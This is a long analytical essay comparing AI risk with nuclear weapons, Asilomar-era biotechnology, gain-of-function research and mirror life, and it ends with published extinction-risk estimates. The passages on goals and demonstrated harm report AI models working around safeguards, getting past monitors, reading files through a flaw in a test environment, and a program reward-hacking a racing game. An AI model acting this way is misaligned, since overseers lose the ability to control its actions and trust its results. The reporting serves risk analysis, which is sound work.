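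The organisers kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. Journalists attended, and lawyers and one or two ethicists spoke, but the public had no part in the decisions. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, complained that the scientists considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial and military uses. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Both may be right, since leaving out the hardest subjects makes agreement easier. Some of the public objected soon afterwards, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own ban in 1976, then set up a review board made up mostly of people who weren't scientists.

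### A treaty without inspectors

Governments had already tried to deal with biological weapons, one of the subjects that Asilomar left out. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on biological weapons, and the wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some used genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had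 caused the outbreak.

The voluntary rules biologists wrote after Asilomar held better than a treaty between governments, though they never faced a government that wanted to break them. NIH could cut off money to anyone who ignored the guidelines, and academic scientists gain little from an experiment they can't publish. A government, by contrast, gains more from a secret weapon when other countries have given theirs up, and the treaty provided for no inspectors to look for one.

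### The ferret experiments

Dual-use research of concern is life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious and widespread harm. The term is narrower than "dual-use" alone, because a determined person could find a harmful use for almost anything in biology. The United States adopted its first policy on such research in 2012, during a dispute about influenza research.

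The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 percent of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier's team altered the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could infect animals in neighbouring cages.

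This is gain-of-function research, which gives an infectious agent new abilities. Supporters say it helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents say that an accident in one laboratory could start the pandemic the work is meant to prevent, and that published methods could help an attacker. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked both teams to leave out the details, but it changed its mind the following March, and the journals published the papers in full.

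In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers agreed to pause their research for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and they resumed work without having convinced their critics. The US government imposed another pause in 2014, following several accidents in federal laboratories, and has since changed the rules repeatedly.

| Date | Action by the US government |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Requires agencies to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins |
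| October 2014 | Pauses funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS viruses |
| December 2017 | Resumes funding, with special review of work on possible pandemic germs |
| May 2024 | Announces a single, broader policy to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | Suspends dangerous gain-of-function research and orders a new policy |
| July 2026 | Bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research |

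*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sets out the present rules. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. Research with a substantial risk of any of these counts as dangerous if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent board must review borderline proposals, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and extending it to such work would need further legislation. It also doesn't cover research done entirely on computers, unless that research involves a country or institution of concern.

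Earlier policies relied partly on lists of known germs. It is clear what a list covers, but it can't include an organism that nobody has thought of. A definition based on consequences can cover new organisms, but it leaves researchers unsure whether their own work is legal to fund. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that the new policy might turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will hamper the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

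The early effects give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. Fifteen years after the ferret experiments, American scientists and officials still disagree about which experiments are too dangerous.

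### Mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which nobody yet knows how to make. Mirror organisms resemble a distant risk from AI more closely than any other danger that biologists have confronted.

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Left alone with suitable food, it would work just as well as an ordinary bacterium. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

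In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, warned that nobody should. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in the journal *Science*, argue step by step that such an organism could be catastrophic:

1. Bacteria often get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them.
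2. The immune system recognises invaders partly by how their molecules fit its own, and mirror molecules would often not fit. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, a step it needs to take before it can produce many antibodies.
3. Mirror bacteria could therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants. They would find enough food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form.
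4. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. They could spread like an invasive species and infect people again and again.

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had initially been sceptical of the danger. They found the safeguards used since Asilomar inadequate. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and another laboratory could deliberately remove the dependence. Antibiotics made from mirror molecules might save some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

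The scientists thought that the ability to make mirror life was "likely at least a decade away". *Danger in the mirror* gives a range of 10 to 30 years. These figures deserve the same caution as dates for human-level AI, because nobody who predicts the first mirror cell has been able to check a prediction against the outcome. Unlike people who make the argument from distance, the scientists saw the delay as a chance to prevent the danger before anyone could create it.

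A letter in *Science* had already warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and that scientists should think the matter through before starting. Hardly anyone did so over the next three decades. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The grantees intended to "safely deploy" the cells.

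The response since 2024 has been much quicker. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes meetings in several countries and commitments by American funders not to pay for the creation of mirror life. At the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference, participants signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The scientists behind the original warning believe that nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. The American funding ban followed in July 2026, but 虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against such work as of that September.

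Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but an important gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that a whole mirror bacterium could escape the immune system. Bacteria are coated with sugars whose handedness varies more than that of proteins, so the body might recognise a mirror bacterium by its coat. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, thinks scientists could test much of this cheaply and without bringing mirror life any closer. Such experiments are worth doing in the meantime, since they could also show that the fear is exaggerated.

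### The case against acting so early

A mirror cell would be very hard to make. The laboratory of Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China, took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, and is still years from success. A cell also needs hundreds or thousands of other components in the right places, and nobody can yet assemble a working cell even from natural parts. Zhu (2025) concludes in *Nature* that mirror organisms are "well beyond the reach of present-day science".

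Zhu therefore thinks it premature to restrict basic research. He compares such limits to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, and says that if such a distant danger justified a moratorium, the same reasoning would justify regulating all sorts of hypothetical dangers in other fields, including computer science. He also says the world could lose medical benefits. Mirror drugs last longer in the body because its enzymes can't break them down, and a mirror ribosome could speed up the search for new ones.

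This careful version of the argument from distance applies to only part of what the other side wants. Adamala and colleagues would forbid the organism itself and a few late steps towards it, such as making a complete set of mirror genes, but they don't propose new limits on mirror drugs or on most research with mirror molecules. Zhu has joined a group of scientists who promise not to create anything that could endanger health or the environment. The two sides disagree mainly about work in between, such as the mirror ribosome. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

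His comparison with alternating current doesn't suit mirror bacteria either. A ban on alternating current would have deprived people of cheap electricity, while a ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. When we lose so little by giving something up, even a small chance of a distant catastrophe is a good reason to do so. The comparison suits the ribosome much better, because the ribosome has valuable uses of its own.

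Zhu proposes waiting until someone builds a self-reproducing natural cell from separate parts. He expects that governments would still have time to act after this checkpoint, because a mirror version would be far harder to build. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that anyone can rely on such signs. They found few dependable early warnings, and containment might already be impossible once the first experiment succeeds. A laboratory might also bypass the checkpoint by gradually converting an ordinary bacterium into a mirror one, though Zhu sees too little evidence that this would work. His checkpoint is a reasonable trigger for limits on intermediate research, but a poor reason to delay a law against the organism itself, because the law could take years to pass and would impose almost no burden in the meantime.

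Kalra and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, also advise the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy could start a competition that everyone should want to avoid. Eleven days before they published this, the US government had banned federal funding for any life-science research done in a "country of concern". Officials can still talk to Chinese scientists, but the ban makes shared experiments harder to arrange.

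### What made early agreement possible

At Asilomar and in the debate about mirror life, scientists could explain how the harm would happen. They could name the organism, say how it would enter the body and suggest experiments to test their explanation. Opponents could then dispute particular steps, as they now do with the sugars on a mirror bacterium, and a good answer could change people's minds.

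Both fields were also small. In 1974 the scientists in the few laboratories that could do the work knew one another, and most American laboratories depended on NIH for money. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, suspects that scientists would find such a consensus harder to reach today because there are more of them and they face stronger commercial pressure. Berg thought the commercial pressure began soon after Asilomar. He told Grace that when Congress considered restricting recombinant DNA, people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. He advised reaching agreement with the public before companies become involved.

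These conditions weren't enough with the ferret experiments. The mechanism was clear, only a few laboratories did the work and nobody was making much money from it. But the researchers believed that their work would help to prevent a pandemic, and some had built careers on it. They agreed to a pause, as the biologists had in 1974, and then went back to work. Asilomar succeeded partly because it required only a temporary pause.

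Of the three cases, only mirror life has led scientists to propose giving up a goal for good, and several of those scientists had once wanted to reach it. They had little to lose, because no company sold mirror bacteria and no patient was waiting for them. Scientists already agree less about the mirror ribosome, which drug developers could use.

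## Where the comparison with earlier technologies holds and where it fails

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The hundreds of people who signed it included more than a hundred professors of AI, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear disarmament. David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter.

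Some signatories had once seemed much less worried. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009, both signed, as did Daniel Dennett, who had called worry about AGI an imprudent pastime.

The sentence is only about priority. Someone could sign it while believing that AI is far less likely than a pandemic to kill anyone in the next ten years, because a danger's priority also depends on how bad it would be and how much extra work would help. The sentence contains no date, probability or proposed measures, which helps explain why so many people could sign it and why it gave officials little guidance.

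The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, replied the same day with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. Pandemics and nuclear war were urgent, in their view, because Covid-19 was still spreading and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They wrote that if the company heads who signed thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those executives should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Since the executives hadn't, Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Lazar and colleagues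 wanted present harms to come first, and expected people misusing AI to become a danger long before AI systems acting on their own.

The inference was weak even in 2023, because a company head who thinks the danger is close may keep building for fear that a rival will get there first. It is weaker now that Demis Hassabis, who signed the statement, expects AGI within two to three years. But it is also harder now for these company heads to explain why they keep building.

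A danger can be called "urgent" either because it could arrive soon, as nuclear war could, or because people have to start preparing for it soon. Lazar and colleagues rely on the first meaning when they rank AI below nuclear war. But they also want "concrete steps" against risks that have not yet appeared, and institutions able to deal with new ones. They would therefore prepare for a distant danger but rank it lower than the signatories did.

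Two years later, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a similar argument in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). It quotes Ng's remark about Mars and concludes that there is "plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That reason no longer held about sixteen months later, when Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cited an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that AI had sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Anthropic's models still fall well short of its researchers, but the models are now much more useful to them than Brookings expected.

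### Three uses of the comparison

People compare AI with nuclear technology and biotechnology to prove that a danger experts dismiss can still arrive, to argue for preparing early, or to find policies worth copying. The technologies need to be much more alike for some of these purposes than for others.

Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and his mistake shows that a danger can be real even if eminent scientists laugh at it. This argument requires hardly any similarity between AI and nuclear technology, and it would work equally well if he had been talking about aircraft. But one counterexample proves only that such mistakes are possible.

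History can also reassure. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists upheavals from the invention of writing to the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually absorbed all of them. Makrehchi expects AI's ordinary effects to be governable too, while accepting a small chance of something far worse. The list is decent evidence about job losses and political turmoil but poor evidence about extinction, because no one would survive an extinction to record it.

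A comparison between AI and another technology can support preparing early even if the two are physically very different, as long as the timing is similar. In both cases, safeguards must take longer to set up than the warning is likely to last, the harm must be hard to reverse, and people must be able to do something useful in advance. Mirror bacteria fit this pattern well. Asilomar fits it less well, because laboratories could already do the experiments. AI fits if the laws and treaties it needs take as long as earlier ones did, though nobody yet knows all the safeguards it will need.

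Copying a policy requires the closest similarity between technologies, but only in the features that make the policy work. Nuclear inspections work because nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and give off radiation. An inspectorate for AI would need something equally scarce and detectable to inspect, and Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic power is no evidence that such a thing exists. The objection that AI is nothing like a bomb may therefore be a good argument against an inspectorate, but not against preparing early.

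### How the three technologies differ

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physical mechanism of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes for misuse, only in outline for loss of control |
| Demonstrated harm | Two cities destroyed | Natural pandemics and laboratory accidents | Nothing on a comparable scale |
| Scarce inputs that governments can control | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Few | Advanced chips |
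| Ease of copying | Hard, even with the design | Organisms copy themselves, but people need skill to handle them | Very easy for anyone who has the trained model |
| Civilian value | Large for reactors, none for warheads | Very large | Very large, across the whole economy |
| Main developers | Governments | Universities and companies | Companies |
| Ease of verification | Moderate for materials | Low | Low for software, higher for chips |
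| Ability to pursue goals | None | None | Some |

By 1939 physicists knew roughly what a bomb would do if a chain reaction worked, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could describe how the bacteria would get past the immune system. People can be just as specific about a terrorist who uses AI to design a germ, but they are much vaguer about how a machine would take over by itself, as Gary Marcus complains. This vagueness is a reason to be less confident that the danger is real, but also less confident that it isn't. Physicists could calculate whether a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, but nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because nobody can list everything that a better planner than any human might try. The vagueness also makes it harder to agree on precautions.

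**Demonstrated harm.** Hiroshima left no doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, and it happened years before arsenals were large enough to threaten civilisation. AI has produced no comparable demonstration. This is evidence that present systems are not yet very dangerous, though developers now report abilities that could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model use a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Neither report is likely to shock governments into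 action as Hiroshima did. Nobody knows whether a survivable demonstration of AI's dangers will come before AI can do irreversible harm.

Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. In a review of research on the nuclear comparison, Hatz describes a proposal by Sastry and colleagues to control chips much as governments control uranium, because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips aren't radioactive. Biology has fewer such bottlenecks because microbes reproduce when fed. AI is therefore easier to control at its source than biotechnology but harder than nuclear weapons. Its advantage over biotechnology may also shrink, because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for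 a given ability, whereas physics fixes the critical mass of uranium.

AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which makes them harder to control. Soviet spies stole designs for the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief with the file and suitable chips could use the model the same day. Makrehchi therefore thinks that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but not in its physics, and that traditional treaties may be too slow for it. Easy copying also weakens controls on chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers can at least guard the file. OpenAI, for instance, has begun encrypting the copies of its models that it saves during training.

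Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how enriched it is, but no such measurement separates safe AI from dangerous AI. Anthropic met this difficulty with Claude Fable 5, which switches to a less capable model when a biology question looks dangerous. It was also switching for people who only wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a change to the safeguards cut these switches by about 85 percent. Limits on AI thus deprive ordinary users of something useful, whereas a ban on mirror bacteria deprives almost nobody. This is a fair argument against broad restrictions, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the technology is. AI's civilian value also gives many people a financial reason to oppose narrow restrictions.

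**Developers.** The American government built the first atomic bomb and could keep the work secret, stop it or give it more money. Private companies build the leading AI models and pay for their own research, so no agency can restrain them by withholding grants, as the National Institutes of Health could with researchers after Asilomar. But governments know how to regulate companies, and Hatz finds that writers on domestic safety rules are quite optimistic. Some would require developers to show beforehand that certain risks stay below a fixed level, as operators of nuclear power stations must. Others would borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Private development therefore makes AI easier to regulate within one country but does little to help with agreements between countries. This domestic advantage would disappear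 if governments took over the most advanced projects for military reasons.

**Verification.** The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Compliance with limits on AI would also be hard to check, because inspectors at a data centre would have trouble telling a dangerous model in training from a harmless one. Hatz reports two answers drawn from nuclear arms control. Mauricio Baker thinks countries could make checks on AI no harder than checks they have managed before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Hickey, who studied the 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, wants engineers to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart. AI is harder to verify than nuclear material, but this is a reason to start soon, because Baker's approach depends on methods being ready before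 they are needed.

Neither a warhead nor a virus has goals or makes plans. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't read the instructions of the laboratory trying to contain it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on superintelligence, therefore looks for precedents among agents instead of devices. It considers cases where a smarter and better organised newcomer remade a place to suit itself, such as humans coming to dominate physically stronger animals.

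A Brookings article takes nearly the opposite view, that even a superintelligent model would be a tool that did nothing unless people told it to. But the article accepts that a tool can acquire harmful subgoals. In one experiment, developers rewarded a program for points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Developers have to guard against such subgoals whether or not the program has goals in the full human sense, so that question matters less than this dispute suggests.

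Developers' observations so far fall between the two views. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around its safeguards in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored, to finish a user's task rather than for any purpose of its own. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when testers instructed it to try. The comparison with humans and animals is too pessimistic for these systems, because companies train them to do what users want and test them before release. It would fit if that training failed in a system much more capable than its supervisors.

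Of all the factors in the table, goals most limit what AI policy can borrow from earlier technologies. Fences, inspectors and airlocks work against material that stays where people put it, and an AI system pursuing a goal may not. The ability to pursue goals has one advantage, because people can use some AI systems to monitor others, which they can't do with uranium.

### What researchers have learned from unlike cases

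Many critics dismiss the nuclear comparison because of differences like these. Hatz tested that objection by reviewing 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four groups, covering the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety. Hatz's central finding is that most of their uses of the comparison don't depend on a close likeness between AI and nuclear technology.

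Some researchers use the comparison to borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack because both would be destroyed. In their proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a country that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage its computers. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races with models of patent races. They find that investment in safety can increase the danger if it encourages a competitor to release an immature system sooner.

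The comparison can also help people learn what to avoid. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead is unlikely to look fair to that country's rivals. For this purpose, differences can be as informative as similarities. Scholars who ask whether an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI would work mostly find that a direct copy wouldn't, but in doing so they identify which of the agency's functions depend on physical material.

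The last use of the comparison is to make ambitious ideas respectable. An official who thinks it absurd to put the most dangerous AI work under international control may reconsider on learning that the United States proposed much the same for uranium in 1946. The precedent helps the plan get a hearing but does little to support it, because the 1946 proposal was never adopted.

Hatz's conclusion is convincing about what the comparison can contribute, but less so about how often it helps. Her review includes only works that look to nuclear history for lessons, so it mostly leaves out writers who decided there were none. She also records what uses scholars find for the comparison, but not whether any resulting policy has succeeded. She notes that the subject may be moving too fast for her field. Earlier studies concentrated on the 1940s, when scientists were warning about a weapon that didn't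 yet exist, while newer ones look at treaties and inspections from later decades.

Comparing AI with several risks at once reduces the temptation to make everything fit one story. Seth Baum and colleagues at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, did this in a 2022 paper. According to the institute's own summary, GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, they chose each risk for a different feature:

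- Biotechnology shows how disputes over a risky but beneficial technology may develop.
- Nuclear weapons show what a race between military powers could be like.
- Global warming shows how profitable companies may play down the harm they do.
- Asteroids show that policymakers can learn to take seriously a danger that at first makes people giggle.

Asteroids are an encouraging precedent for people whose concerns about AI are ridiculed. But Baum and colleagues conclude that efforts against a global risk often depend on support from the people who stand to lose by them, and astronomers never had to win over an industry that profited from asteroids. Global warming is closer to AI in this respect, but fossil fuel companies tried to play down the danger of their product, while the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that theirs might cause extinction. Lazar and colleagues suspect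 that these executives would gain from the rules they propose, which would make their support less of a sacrifice than it looks.

Two of the paper's more sobering lessons are that extreme severity may not be enough to make people act, and that incentives and intellectual background influence how people perceive a global risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain. The size of the risk from AI is very uncertain, so the second lesson applies both to executives with shares in AI companies and to researchers whose careers depend on the danger being real.

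### When AI helps people make pathogens

The 2023 statement lists AI and pandemics separately, but AI may help someone cause a pandemic. Lazar and colleagues had this kind of danger in mind when they wrote that a "rogue human" with AI would come before a rogue AI. This danger doesn't require human-level AI, so the argument from distance doesn't apply to it. In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected their upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk class for biology, meaning the models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons (Fortune, 2025).

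AI models were already outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory work when the company Active Site tested whether they help beginners do that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day trying to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

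The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference far from statistically significant. The largest gain on a single task was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

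A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had just a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters also expected more successes, predicting rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Forecasters who had underestimated AI in mathematics overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, which fits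 the view that progress is slower where people have to work with their hands.

Hong and colleagues have some evidence about why. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell that they were wrong. Both the participants with AI and those without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. As the weeks passed, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

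Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, so a real attacker would face further obstacles. But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants were not especially skilled at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

Developers have since classed newer models as more dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 stated that the company could not rule out that the model would seriously help people make such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts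 a team would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. It classified Mythos 5.1 the same way in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic gives the public a version with strong biology safeguards and lets organisations doing beneficial biomedical research apply for a version with fewer.

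The November tests show how close such a judgment can be. Anthropic asked teams to carry out demanding projects with the model's help, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the sixteen participants in that project said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made subtle errors in judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but he asks what result would have crossed it and doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, knew of no automated test that Anthropic had introduced since May for the higher threshold.

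These classifications don't contradict the trial, because Anthropic judged newer models, and did so partly by how well they assist trained people, who can recognise a wrong answer. But Anthropic also judged that a model could help someone with only a basic technical background, and the trial's participants were fairly similar to such people. For that group, repeating the trial with a 2026 model would be more convincing than any written test.

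The overlap also means that preparing for AI can include defending against pathogens. Vaccines that researchers can design quickly, cleaner indoor air and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would all help against a pathogen made with AI. They would be worth having even if nobody ever made such a pathogen, because most of them also work against natural diseases.

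## How estimates of extinction risk from AI, engineered disease and nuclear war compare

The 2023 statement put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war without giving probabilities. Other sources give estimates for all three. Participants at a July 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk filled in an informal survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers and advises readers to take them "with a grain of salt". Toby Ord gave estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the same risks and tried to change one another's minds.

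| Estimate | Who gave it | Outcome and period | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference participants (median) | Extinction before 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
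| Tournament, 2022 | Experts on each risk (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | One safety researcher | AI kills all humans within ten years | Above 10% | not given | not given |

AI has the highest figure in every row that covers all three risks, but the sizes of the estimates vary widely. Ord's estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', while his estimate for engineered disease is 330 times theirs. Rose Hadshar points out in a summary of the tournament's AI forecasts that Ord was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, and that his period ends twenty years later. These differences explain part of the gap, but neither comes close to explaining a factor of 330.

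### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams, which discussed the forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for high and low figures. Participants gave their final forecasts at the end of a fourth stage.

The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) found that forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as those rewarded according to real outcomes. Nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts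 about 2100.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction from AI. The median was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting events. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts together.

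The figures for engineered disease are the weakest. The organisers kept questions about the worst pandemics out of the main debate, because detailed arguments about how to kill everyone might help someone do it. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys, without giving reasons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that seven biological risk experts completed the final survey. It also says that every group ranked disease below nuclear war as a cause of extinction, which doesn't fit the specialists' medians of 1 percent for disease and 0.55 percent for nuclear war. With seven disease specialists and thirteen nuclear specialists, the groups are too small for the order to mean much.

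### Why AI ranks first for extinction

The tournament also covered catastrophes, meaning events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought such an event was to kill nearly everyone.

| Group and risk | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
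|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
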